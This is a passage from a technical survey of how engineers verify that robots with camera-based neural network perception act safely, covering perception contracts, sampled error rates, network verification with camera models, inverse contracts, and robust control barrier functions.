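| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 57.0% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| Pooled | 30.7% | 46.2% |

For an aircraft that starts centred and straight, the figure pooled across lighting conditions is ten times the true figure in good light and little more than half the true figure in the dark. The pooled figure doesn't describe any real taxiing run, because no run has that mixture of light.

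Watson and colleagues warn against taking the exact numbers too seriously, because the model has only 15 safe states. The model also assumes that the chance of each estimate depends only on the current state and light. If a stain on the taxiway causes wrong estimates for ten frames, the model treats them as ten independent draws from the table, so, like the frame-by-frame calculation, it doesn't account for clustered errors.

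The table also treats measured frequencies as exact. In a second study, of a model racing car with a laser scanner, Watson and colleagues obtained a failure probability of zero for any number of straight track segments. This is presumably because certain misreadings never occurred in about 1,000 simulated scans per state. But 1,000 scans without a misreading show only that its rate is below 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

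*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* deals with this by entering a confidence interval in the table instead of a single frequency. The model checker then uses the probabilities within those intervals that are worst for safety. The result is a lower bound on the robot's probability of success, which holds with a chosen level of confidence in the data, such as 95 percent.

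The guarantee can be very cautious. In one test, a simulated agent had to cross a square to a waypoint whose position it could estimate only roughly. The data were 200 estimates in each of 576 cells. From the far corner, the method guaranteed only a 69 percent chance of success, but the agent succeeded in all 4,000 simulated runs in unchanged conditions. Even 200 clean estimates in a cell can't rule out an error that occurs about 1 percent of the time, so the model checker has to assume such errors wherever they would do harm. In a hill-climbing task, the guarantee reached 99.9 percent, but the car started near the top and close to full speed.

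### When the samples no longer match

All these calculations assume that the samples resemble later use. A difference between the two is called distribution shift, and the average rate is especially sensitive to it. Suppose a network fails in half of all frames with sun glare and never otherwise. If 2 percent of the samples have glare, the measured failure rate is 1 percent. On a runway that faces the evening sun, where glare appears 40 percent of the time, the same network would fail in 20 percent of frames.

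The guarantee can hold even if the training images differ from later ones. Geng and colleagues trained the network for their hill-climbing car on clear images, then ran the car with blurred ones. The bounds still held because the team had also calibrated on blurred images.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* also offers a check for a new environment. Engineers collect fresh estimates there and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. For the waypoint task, this probability was between 65 and 78 percent in four unchanged environments and zero in ten shifted ones. The agent's success rate in the shifted environments had fallen to between 2.5 and 50.5 percent.

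This test was easy because even the smallest shift included moved the estimated waypoint by 2.45 units, and the agent had to get within 2 units of the real one. The comparison left out smaller shifts because it was unclear whether they counted as new environments. The reported probability is also a median over the cells, so up to half of them may fit worse, but the safety guarantee requires the intervals to hold in every cell. The check seems useful as a warning, but a reported probability of 70 percent does not mean that the old guarantee holds with 70 percent probability.

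A robot can cause the shift itself. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal calibration to block actions that could be unsafe given the likely perception errors. The calibration images came from a simulated robot placed at random on a taxiway. Once the software starts blocking actions, the robot visits a different mix of states, and the calibration images no longer represent what its camera records. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting more images while the robot drives with this software, recalibrating and repeating, but they leave open whether this leads to the guarantee they want.

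### When someone chooses the conditions

A sampled failure rate only covers conditions that arise by chance. If a network fails on one image in a million, a test with 180,000 samples will probably miss the failure, and a robot may run for hours without encountering it. But an attacker who knows the image can make the network fail every time by putting that image in front of the camera.

The definition of conformance covers every condition in the set E, however the condition came about. Testing on samples weakens this to a claim about the average. A proof over all images in a set would restore the stronger claim for that set. Neither the test nor the contract covers an attack outside E, such as a pattern printed on the runway when the samples varied only light and fog.

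Sampling can still give a bound when the attacker can only choose among conditions that engineers have tested one by one. Watson and colleagues look for a restriction on the aircraft's likely positions that still holds after the aircraft gets safely through any one scenario, and under which each scenario fails with probability at most ε. The chance of failure over k scenarios is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, even if an attacker chooses their order. For TaxiNet in bright and dark conditions, they could prove this with ε at 0.306, which limits the chance of failure to 52 percent over two scenarios and 84 percent over five. In bright light alone, ε can be 0.01, which keeps the chance of failure over ten scenarios below 10 percent.

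The adversary in this rule can change the lighting but can't alter the images, which the model still draws at random within each light condition. Protecting against even this limited adversary takes much more testing than showing a low average failure rate. To show at 95 percent confidence that a module fails in fewer than 1 percent of cases on average, engineers need 299 samples with no failures. If the adversary can pick any of 100 light conditions, each condition needs its own 299 samples with no failures, or about 30,000 in total. An adversary who can alter individual pixels has more images to choose from than anyone could sample.

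## Can a neural network be proved to meet a perception contract?

A proof can cover more images than anyone could sample, because verification software can bound a network's output over a whole set of images at once. To prove that a network meets its contract this way, engineers would have to describe every image the camera could record in each true state, then show that the contract permits the network's estimate for each image.

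Many researchers doubt that anyone can do this for a realistic robot. Their argument has four premises, all of which appear in the survey by Mitra and colleagues:

1. No formula specifies which images match which true state.
2. Perception networks are too large for verifiers. Some have billions of parameters.
3. Nobody can list everything in the environment that might alter an image.
4. Networks are sensitive to slight changes, so a result about one image may fail for a nearly identical one.

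*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls modelling the environment the main obstacle. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) notes that a slight change of camera angle can alter every pixel. Verifiers usually describe image changes by limiting how far each pixel may change, but a limit that covered a turning camera would be too loose to prove anything.

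Both groups still build such proofs. They address the first premise by supplying the missing formula, a camera model that maps a true state to an image.

### From pose to pixels to estimate

A camera model maps states to images, and the network maps images to estimates. Together, they map states to estimates, which is the relation a contract restricts.

The robot driving towards a wall at 1.5 m/s shows how the bounds pass through. Suppose the wall carries a dark marker 0.2 m tall, and the robot has an ideal pinhole camera with a focal length of 300 pixels. At a distance of d metres, the marker is 300 × 0.2/d = 60/d pixels tall in the image. A tiny network adds up one column of pixels, counting dark as 1 and light as 0, to get n. Its distance estimate in metres is

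0.60 + 0.008 · max(0, 100 − n)

Large networks apply the max(0, ·) operation, called a ReLU, many thousands of times. A verifier bounds the estimate for all distances from 0.70 to 0.72 m by working through the loop in order.

1. State to pixels: the marker is between 83.3 and 85.7 pixels tall. At least 83 pixels are dark, up to three more may be, and the rest are light.
2. Pixels to estimate: n lies between 83 and 86, so the estimate lies between 0.712 and 0.736 m.
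3. Estimate to command: the checker brakes at any estimate up to 0.8625 m, so it always brakes here.
4. Command to next state: braking at 2 m/s² for 0.2 s takes the robot 0.26 m forward and slows it to 1.1 m/s. The next distance lies between 0.44 and 0.46 m, and the robot needs only 0.30 m to stop.

The first two steps prove that the network meets the contract on every image the camera model can produce in this 2 cm band. Beyond 0.8625 m the contract permits any estimate, so engineers need to repeat the steps only for the nearer bands. At 0.8625 m itself, n is at least 69 and the estimate is at most 0.848 m, so the robot brakes there too.

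The proof treats environment conditions as extra ranges. Suppose haze can fade the marker's pixels from 1 to as little as 0.9. In the same band, n can then fall to 74.7 and the estimate can rise to 0.80 m, which still makes the robot brake. If haze can fade the pixels to 0.8, the estimate can reach 0.87 m and the proof correctly fails, because this network would let the robot drive on in such haze.

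A proof can also fail when the network does meet the contract. If the verifier treats the three uncertain pixels as independent, its set of images includes impossible ones, such as a marker with a gap near its edge. With larger images and deeper networks, these impossible cases accumulate until the bound on the estimate is too wide to use. Verifiers limit this widening by splitting the states into smaller bands and by bounding each pixel with a linear function of the state, which preserves some of the connection between pixels.

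### Camera models built from geometry

In 2022, Ulices Santa Cruz and Yasser Shoukry published NNLander-VeriF, an early system of this kind for aircraft landing. They rewrote the equations of a pinhole camera facing a runway as a neural network, joined it to the network that flew the aircraft, and checked the combined network with an ordinary neural network verifier. The images were black and white and only 16×16 pixels. Mitra and colleagues note that each new environment also needed a new camera model.

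Another group divided space into regions so that the camera records exactly the same image from every point in a region, and the verifier had to process each image only once. The number of regions can be as large as the number of possible images. The method took about an hour on the largest scenes the group tried, which had up to 800 triangle edges. A later version that handles sets of similar images together scaled much better.

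Estornell and colleagues work with colour images of up to 100×100 pixels and allow several objects to move in different ways. They tested three standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, controlling a pendulum, and controlling Acrobot, a two-link arm. Their six-layer networks turn images directly into commands, without a separate estimate.

Each moving part has its own image layer and its own movement. In Acrobot, for example, the first link rotates about a fixed point, while the second rotates about the end of the first. For a range of joint angles, such as 45 to 50 degrees, a program called DeepG finds two linear functions of the movement that bound each pixel's value from below and above. CROWN, the tool that Li and colleagues used for aircraft landing, then combines the layers, accounting for parts that hide others, and carries the bounds through the network and the equations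 of motion. This produces a box that contains every possible next state, and the same steps can be repeated from that box.

| Time to bound the images for one step | 10×10 pixels | 100×100 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.12 s | 4.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 2.5 s | 17 s |
| Acrobot | 2.3 s | 26 s |

The larger images have 100 times as many pixels but took only 7 to 36 times as long, on a single desktop computer. Looseness is a bigger problem than running time, because the boxes grow with every step. For Acrobot, they grew fastest with the largest images, but Estornell and colleagues trained a separate controller for each image size, so they can't tell whether the images or the controllers caused this. This growth would matter less for a perception contract, because its safety theorem needs bounds for only one step, though from every state in the invariant.

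These results cover drawings of rigid parts on a fixed background. The experiments varied only position and angle, although the method can also represent changes in brightness and contrast.

### A certified bound for a real road sign

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) comes closer to modelling real cameras. It considers flat objects of known shape, using a slow-vehicle road sign and a 0.3 m by 0.1 m model of runway markings as examples. It uses the object's dimensions and the camera's focal length to derive a function that turns any camera pose (position and orientation) into a 640×480-pixel black-and-white image. Corners in these images lie within about 3 pixels of where they appear in real photographs of the sign.

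They use the function to train a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers to estimate the pose. Next they test the network at every pose on a grid with steps of 50 mm and 5 degrees, which gives 1.58 million poses for the sign and 5.83 million for the runway. A theorem is then supposed to extend the result to all the poses in between:

error ≤ (δ + η)(L_c · L_n + 1) + ε

Here ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid step, and δ is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image. L_c bounds how fast the image changes as the camera moves, and L_n bounds how fast the estimate changes as the image changes.

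| | Largest error on the grid | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, position | 375 mm | 434 mm |
| Sign, angle | 16.0° | 21.8° |
| Runway, position | 1,963 mm | 2,033 mm |
| Runway, angle | 24.5° | 31.5° |

The grid errors test the network thoroughly on model images, but the certified bounds do not follow from them, because no finite L_c exists for this camera. Each pixel is either black or white, so as the camera moves, the image stays the same until a pixel flips, and an arbitrarily small movement can flip one. Santa Cruz and colleagues set L_c to 1. They also set δ to zero because no two poses on the grid gave the same image, though they acknowledge that poses less than a pixel apart inevitably do.

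The reported L_n for the sign, 0.1651, raises a further doubt. Two black-and-white images of this size differ by at most 554 in the paper's norm for pixel noise. If L_n is in millimetres, as the formula requires, no two estimates could be more than 92 mm apart. But the network's estimates follow the camera over more than a metre with errors below 0.4 m, so some of them must be more than 92 mm apart.

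Bounding the pixels for each grid cell, as in the wall example, would soundly cover the poses between grid points, but the bounds might be much wider. Even the published bounds are too wide for many robots. The robot with a 0.3 m safety margin could not use a distance estimate that might be off by 434 mm. The runway bound of 2 m applies to a camera between 1.2 and 4 m from the markings. Geometric methods that match known points on the sign were usually far more accurate, with a median position error of about 4 mm for the best of them, compared with 57 mm for the network. However, they found no usable answer for at least 14 percent of the poses, and some of their orientation estimates were badly wrong.

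Still, this work and that of Estornell and colleagues show that the first premise is too strong. Road signs and runway markings have standard dimensions, so a formula can specify which image matches which pose, but nobody has a comparable formula for pedestrians.

### Surrogates learned from images

Where no formula exists, researchers can train a second network to generate images from states and stand in for the camera. In 2022, Sydney Katz and colleagues did this for the taxiing aircraft with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that another network can't distinguish from real ones. The images were 8×16 pixels. Besides the aircraft's position and heading, the GAN took two random numbers that accounted for all other variation. These numbers have no direct physical meaning, so a proof that covers a range of them does not cover any definite range of weather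 or light.

Akinwande and colleagues replace the random numbers with physical quantities. Their surrogate, which they call a stochastic world model, generates 32×32 colour images of the road ahead of a car. Its inputs are the state and the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. It has only 28,591 parameters, and they trained it on images from the CARLA driving simulator in about 30 seconds. They built it using only operations that standard verifiers can bound.

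The task is to stop a car before it hits a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from an image, and another uses the estimate and the true speed to set the brakes 20 times a second. The starting states cover distances from 0 to 60 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, divided into 10,000 cells. For each cell, the procedure first simulates thousands of runs to look for a crash. If it finds none, it bounds the car's motion forwards from the cell, splits the cell where the bounds are too loose, and then works backwards from the crash states to show that the car can't reach them. The table compares the results with those of Feiyang Cai and colleagues, who introduced the task in 2025.

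| Surrogate | Verified by | Proved safe | Crash found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The procedure resolved every greyscale cell. In the colour version, 1,825 cells were unresolved, but the procedure had not yet analysed 1,822 of them. Akinwande and colleagues expect the whole colour grid to take about 3,600 GPU-hours. With the older GAN for colour images, the problem was too large to fit in the memory of an Nvidia H100 GPU.

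Many of these cells are weak tests of perception. The simulated car decelerates at 2.53 m/s² with no braking and at 7.93 m/s² with full braking. By these figures, about 38 percent of the starting states are safe even if the car never brakes, and about 32 percent end in a crash whatever the controller does. Perception can affect the outcome only in the remaining 30 percent. The greyscale proof covers most of these states as well. This is a real advance, because the earlier method proved fewer cells safe than would be safe without any braking.

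### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The same experiments show how the compute needed depends on the network. Akinwande and colleagues gave three versions of the distance estimator 10 GPU-hours each on the colour task.

| Distance estimator | Parameters | Average error | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.38 m | 120 |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 0.38 m | 55 |
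| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 0.17 m | 10 |

Verifiers still lack efficient ways to bound attention, the core operation in transformer networks. The most accurate estimator was the hardest to verify, and the main colour result uses the convolutional estimator instead. Akinwande and colleagues have not verified the task with the original estimator.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 30 sets of problems from the yearly contest for network verifiers. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. Some of the VGG-16 problems change a single pixel, and others change every pixel slightly. A problem's inclusion in the contest shows that researchers consider it worth attempting, but not that verifiers can solve it.

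The problems closest to robot perception use much smaller or simpler networks. For an object detector based on YOLOv2, the proposers replaced the main part with a much smaller network and reduced the images to 52×52 pixels. The detector passes if at least one of its boxes still identifies the object. The two vision transformers have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible. They classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

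Camera movement is also very limited. In one set, networks with up to 7.4 million parameters recognise indoor objects while the camera moves by, for example, 10 micrometres either way or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Covering 1 m of travel along one axis would take 50,000 separate proofs, each spanning 20 micrometres.

Another set comes close to a conformance proof. It joins an image generator to a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle in the image. The verifier must show that whenever the distance given to the generator lies in a small range, the estimate lies in a slightly larger one. These joined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters but only five inputs. A camera model therefore also lets the verifier search over a few physical quantities instead of thousands of independent pixels.

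The size premise has therefore weakened for small networks designed with verification in mind. It still holds for the large off-the-shelf networks that most robots would use, and certainly for those with billions of parameters. The limits may keep moving, partly because verifiers have become easier to write. Researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with the AI system Claude Code.

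A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and two of its problem sets exist mainly to expose faulty tools. Rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds are another risk, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that their bounds account for them. A proof applies to only one version of a network, so retraining adds more work. Mitra and colleagues list transferring proofs between versions as an open problem.

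### Small crafted changes

Unlike random tests, a verifier can prove that a network's output stays correct under every change to an image up to a given size, including the rare ones an attacker would search for. Most network verifiers were designed for this problem. The usual limit lets each pixel's brightness change independently by up to a few steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

This kind of protection reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to be easy to certify. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer.

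| Images | Permitted change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2 steps | 84% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 steps | 57% | 35% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1 step | 41% | 28% |

The verifier had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and ran out of time on 5 percent of all images tested. Recognising one known sign is easier than sorting varied photographs, so a robot with a narrow task might do better. But a contract has to hold in every state of the invariant, and a network that can be proved right on two images in three is far from meeting that requirement.

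Attackers can also alter the scene. A sticker on a sign changes only a few pixels but changes them completely, so a small limit on the change per pixel does not cover it. Santa Cruz and colleagues instead limit the number of changed pixels and allow those pixels to form any pattern. Changing up to k pixels then adds at most L_n·√k to the error, whether the cause is sensor noise or a deliberate pattern. This part of their argument depends on a correct value for L_n but not on L_c. The limit does not cover large obstructions or overall changes in lighting.

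The fourth premise is thus as much a reason to want proofs as an objection to them. Verifiers can handle crafted changes within a stated limit, but nobody has a limit that covers everything an attacker might do to a scene and is still narrow enough for a useful proof.

### The camera model becomes the new assumption

Every proof described here is about images from a camera model. To apply a proof to a robot, engineers must assume that the real camera's image in any given state is one the model can produce for that state. If g is the camera model and Z is the range of conditions it covers, the real image in state x must lie in the set g(x, Z). The proof therefore replaces an unproved assumption about the network with an unproved assumption about the camera.

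In some ways the new assumption is easier to work with. It does not depend on the network, so engineers can check a camera model once and reuse it after retraining the network. They can also compare the model's images with photographs to find where they are wrong. For a flat sign, most of the model is ordinary optics.

However, the assumption can be much stronger than the contract. A contract restricts a few numbers, such as distance and heading, while a camera model has to get thousands of pixels right. The proof does not cover a real image that differs from all the model's images, even if the network would still produce a good estimate from it.

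The learned surrogates are not accurate enough to meet the assumption. On simulated frames not used in training, the colour world model's typical pixel error was about 30 brightness steps out of 255 (0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1). The greyscale GAN, for which the proof is complete, was off by about 47 steps, and Akinwande and colleagues note that it loses the structure of the scene. Covering these errors would mean letting every pixel vary by that much around the surrogate's image, and verifiers already struggle when pixels vary by 8 steps. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their surrogate to the camera it replaces, and they have not yet trained it on real images.

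Santa Cruz and colleagues did use a real event camera, which records changes in brightness. Software averaged ten frames, converted the result to black and white and removed small specks before passing the image to the network. Their guarantee applies only if the processed image differs from the ideal one by no more than the permitted number of pixels. Only measurement can show how often that is true, so the last step of the argument again depends on samples.

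The proof therefore still depends on an assumption about the environment. A camera model, like a contract learned from samples, covers only the conditions that its designers included. Adding a condition such as rain would require a reliable description of how rain changes the image.

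## How can a robot act safely on an estimate that may be wrong?

A perception contract starts from the true state, but a running robot has only the estimate. To use the contract, the robot needs the set of true states that could have produced that estimate.

### Running the contract backwards

The inverse perception contract gives this set. For a contract M and an estimate y,

M⁻¹(y) = { x : y is in M(x) }

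Suppose a contract limits the distance error to 0.3 m, and perception reports a wall 0.90 m away. The contract allows that report for any true distance from 0.60 to 1.20 m, so M⁻¹(0.90) is that range.

If perception conforms to the contract, the set always contains the true state. Miao and colleagues prove this as follows. Suppose the robot is in state x under conditions e, so its estimate is y = h(x, e). Conformance means that y is in M(x). The set M⁻¹(y) contains every state whose permitted estimates include y, so it contains x. If perception does not conform, the set may leave out the true state, and inspecting the set would not show the error.

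A contract that works well in a safety proof can be nearly useless for inferring the true value from an estimate. The most permissive wall contract allows any estimate when the wall is more than 0.8625 m away, so an estimate of 0.50 m is compatible with a wall at any distance. That is enough to decide whether to brake, but a robot passing close to the wall needs a smaller set of possible distances. Researchers therefore usually learn the inverse contract directly from recorded pairs of estimates and true values.

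### A quadcopter that measures again

Sun and colleagues did this for a small quadcopter that had to find a landing pad with its camera. Motion-capture cameras in the room tracked the quadcopter, but the images from the quadcopter's own camera lagged behind the tracking data. This lag caused most of the error in the pad's estimated position.

The inverse contract is a neural network that takes the quadcopter's state and the estimated pad position and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the pad. Training on 5,000 recorded pairs penalised both ellipsoids that missed the pad and large ellipsoids. Without the size penalty, the network could have avoided every miss by returning an ellipsoid as big as the room.

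The quadcopter uses the ellipsoid as follows.

1. Estimate the pad's position and compute the ellipsoid.
2. If the ellipsoid fits inside a box measuring 10 × 10 × 5 cm, fly to its centre, descend and turn off the motors.
3. Otherwise, fly towards the centre but stop at the ellipsoid's surface, so as not to hit the pad, and measure again.

With the pad in ten random places, the quadcopter landed safely all ten times. A version that trusted its first estimate failed nine times.

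In a separate test flight, the ellipsoid missed the pad in 0.19 percent of measurements. When the camera was set to store five images instead of one before passing them on, the images lagged further behind and the miss rate rose to 11.05 percent. The 0.19 percent is an average over all measurements, but the quadcopter lands only when the ellipsoid is small. If small ellipsoids miss more often than large ones, landing is riskier than the average suggests.

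Sun and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the miss rate, but it is probably too loose to be informative here, so the landings are better evidence. One of the bound's terms grows with √(p/N), where p is the number of network parameters and N the number of samples. Judging by its layer sizes, the network has about 10,900 parameters, more than twice the number of samples. That makes the term about 18 times a ratio of constants that Sun and colleagues do not report, so the bound may exceed 1, which would be uninformative for a probability.

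A single ellipsoid describes some errors poorly. If an obstacle could be in either of two places, one ellipsoid that covers both also blocks the free space between them. *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation* (Du, Kim and Lyu, 2026) uses several smaller ellipsoids instead, and a planner steers around each one. The guarantee concerns the average share of obstacle points that the ellipsoids cover, so part of an obstacle can still stick out. It is also weaker than a bound on actual misses, because it bounds a smoothed score that counts a point just outside an ellipsoid as nearly half covered.

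### Acting on the riskiest state

Once the robot has a set of possible states, it has to choose a command. Miao and colleagues make the controller act at each step as if the most dangerous of these states were the true one.

1. Query a Bayesian neural network many times with the estimate. The weights of such a network are random, so it returns a spread of possible states, which serves as M⁻¹(y).
2. Discard the states outside the invariant R.
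3. Pick the remaining state with the highest risk score J.
4. Give the controller the estimate that perfect perception would return in that state.

For the robot and the wall, this is the same as adding a margin. When the estimate is 0.90 m, the riskiest possible distance is 0.60 m, so the robot brakes.

The method assumes that if J gives state x₁ at least as high a score as x₂, every command that keeps the robot in R from x₁ also keeps it in R from x₂. This is true of a single wall at a given speed, because a command that is safe with the wall 0.60 m away is also safe with the wall 1.20 m away.

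Miao and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the robot never leaves R if perception conforms to the contract. Suppose the robot is in R now. Because perception conforms, the true state is among the candidates, so at least one candidate is left after step 2. The chosen state is in R, and the controller's command would keep the robot in R if it started from that state. The true state's score is no higher than the chosen state's, so the command also keeps the robot in R from the true state. The same argument applies at each later step.

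They tested the method in the CARLA simulator on a car that follows its lane behind another vehicle. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With real perception software, it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in all 45 scenarios with fog or rain. The correction made 33 of these safe, and the 9 clear-weather scenarios stayed safe.

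Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to sets that left out the true state. That is probably only part of the explanation. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time, so misses must have been common in the successful runs as well. The controller also made a large difference:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by correction |
|---|---|---|
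| Pure Pursuit | 15 of 18 | 6 of 15 |
| Stanley | 15 of 18 | 12 of 15 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 of 18 | 15 of 15 |

All three controllers drove on the same roads in the same weather with the same learned sets. Some may tolerate a missed state better than others, or steer the car into places where misses are rarer.

The corrected runs took 2.8 percent longer on average than runs with perfect perception. In clear weather, when the car did not need the correction, the delay was about 2.6 percent. These figures leave out the 12 runs that failed.

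### Hazards on both sides

The ranking assumption fails when a robot has hazards on both sides. Suppose a robot in a narrow corridor would touch a wall if it moved more than 0.3 m to either side of the centre line. It can shift sideways by up to 0.1 m per step, and its position estimate may be off by up to 0.25 m. If the estimate puts it on the centre line, it may actually be up to 0.25 m to the left or right.

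If the risk score is distance from the centre line, the two ends of this range have the same score. Suppose the software picks the right-hand end and the controller shifts the robot 0.1 m to the left. If the robot was at the left-hand end, it is now 0.35 m from the centre line and has hit the wall. Driving straight ahead would have been safe from every possible position.

The assumption requires that, for any two states, the safe commands of at least one are all safe in the other. At the right-hand end, the robot can safely shift up to 0.1 m left or 0.05 m right. At the left-hand end, it can safely shift up to 0.05 m left or 0.1 m right. Neither range contains the other, so no risk score can rank these two positions.

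A car in a traffic lane also has hazards on both sides. Miao and colleagues illustrate their assumption by comparing a car at the edge of its lane with one in the centre, but the assumption fails when the left edge is compared with the right edge. In their experiments, the score combined heading, lane position and distance to the vehicle ahead, with weights chosen by trial and error, and no choice of weights can fix this failure. The method can still work in practice because the candidates often all lie on the same side of the lane. It becomes dangerous when the uncertainty is large enough to include positions near both edges.

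A safer rule is to choose a command that is safe in every candidate state. In the corridor, this allows any shift of up to 0.05 m in either direction. The rule needs no ranking, but checking a command against every possible state is usually too slow for a controller that runs hundreds of times per second.

### Building the error into the controller

Dean and colleagues replace that check with a single inequality that is slightly too strict. They start from a control barrier function B, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. A controller keeps the robot safe if B never falls too fast:

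P(x) + Q(x)u ≥ −αB(x)

The left-hand side is the rate at which B changes. P(x) is the part that does not depend on the command u, and Q(x) is the effect of the command. The constant α sets how fast the robot may approach the boundary. The maximum rate at which B may fall shrinks towards zero as B does.

The robot has only an estimate x̂, which is at most ε away from the true state. Let L_P, L_Q and L_B be limits on how much P, Q and αB can change per unit of distance between two states. The measurement-robust version of the inequality is

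P(x̂) + Q(x̂)u − ε(L_P + L_B + L_Q‖u‖) ≥ −αB(x̂)

The subtracted term is the margin for estimation error. Moving from the estimate to the true state can worsen the three terms by at most εL_P + εL_Q‖u‖ + εL_B in total, so if the robust inequality holds at the estimate, the ordinary one holds at the true state. The margin grows with the size of the command because an error in the state also makes the command's effect less certain.

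For a robot that directly controls its speed u towards a wall, B is the distance d to the wall. The ordinary inequality becomes u ≤ αd and the robust one becomes u ≤ α(d̂ − ε), where d̂ is the estimated distance and ε is the error bound. With α = 1 per second and a 0.3 m error bound, a robot that estimates the wall to be 1 m away may drive at up to 0.7 m/s instead of 1 m/s.

If ε is too large, no command satisfies the robust inequality. Dean and colleagues show that a solution exists as long as

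ε < max( ‖Q(x̂)‖ / L_Q , (P(x̂) + αB(x̂)) / (L_P + L_B) )

The first quantity is large when the robot's commands have a strong and predictable effect on safety, and the second is large when the robot would be safe with no command. The first also assumes that commands can be arbitrarily large, which no motor allows. Engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the controller violate the inequality but heavily penalizes it for doing so. With the slack variable, the software always returns a command, but that command may be unsafe.

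Dean and colleagues tested this on a simulated Segway, which had to keep its tilt within limits while estimating its position and tilt from camera images. The ordinary controller left the safe set, but the robust one stayed inside it even though its largest estimation error reached 0.201, just over the 0.2 it allowed for.

In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on a real Segway driving at 1 m/s towards a limit 2 m from the origin of its starting area. They set the error bound ε to 0.4 m after comparing the Segway's camera-based position estimates with motion-capture data. Under the ordinary controller, the Segway's true position crossed the limit even though its estimated position did not. The robust controller kept both within the limit. The test shows that the method can run on real hardware, but it provides little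 evidence about unfamiliar surroundings because it covered one simple scenario and used an error bound measured on the same Segway.

The guarantee depends on the error bound ε being correct, and many controller designs take that bound as given. *Policy Library CBF* (2026), for instance, assumes that the robot's map of safe space already allows for sensing errors, and treats certifying the perception software as outside its scope. In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) design a controller without needing to know the size of the error in advance. Engineers still have to find a suitable barrier function, which is often difficult.

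### Assuming the worst error at every moment

Engineers who already have a controller may prefer to find out how much error it can tolerate. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) describes RoVer-CoRe, a method that computes every starting state from which some sequence of bounded errors would lead to a failure.

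It gives each state x a value V(x), the smallest safety margin that the robot would have before a set time if perception always made the worst possible error. A value of zero or less means that the robot could fail. The software starts with the distance from each state to the nearest failure and works backwards in time. At each step, it finds the error e that reduces V fastest:

min over e of ∇V(x) · f(x, g(x + e))

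Here f gives the state's rate of change and g is the controller, which receives the estimate x + e. For a simple controller, the software can solve this minimisation exactly. For a neural network, it uses a verifier to bound the commands the network might give, a method that is sound but more cautious.

In the first case study, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s while a network estimates its position and heading from camera images. The aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centre line for 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues set the error bounds to cover a chosen share of the errors on test images. They could prove the original controller safe with bounds covering up to 99.68 percent of these errors. With bounds covering 99.7 percent, it was unsafe, but controllers with different steering gains were still safe.

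If errors were independent, an aircraft that records ten frames per second would have only about a 53 percent chance of getting through the 20 seconds without an error outside the bounds, even with 99.68 percent coverage. But the analysis assumes that every error within the bounds is the worst one possible, which is unlikely with a real network, so the true risk could be much lower than either percentage implies.

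The second case study is a lunar rover that tracks its position with a camera. In the dark, its position error may grow by 0.1 m per second along each axis. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. For each state, Lin and colleagues compute how long the rover can drive in the dark before the worst errors could take it to a state where even perfect perception could not keep it safe. The rover turns on its lights just before then. A neural network controller needs the lights slightly earlier than the controller it was trained to imitate, partly because the verifier's bounds on the network's commands are loose.

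Random testing would have made the rover seem safer than it was. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each starting state and still missed many states from which the rover could crash, because random errors rarely combine in the worst way. The drawback of the grid is its size, which is already 100 million points for the rover's four variables.

### Monitoring the assumptions

All these methods fail if the error exceeds its assumed bound, so a robot also needs a way to notice when this might be happening. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents monitors that estimate the probability that a proof's assumptions still hold.

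1. Prove the system safe and write down the assumptions, such as "the robot started in the verified region" and "the sensor readings fit the model of motion".
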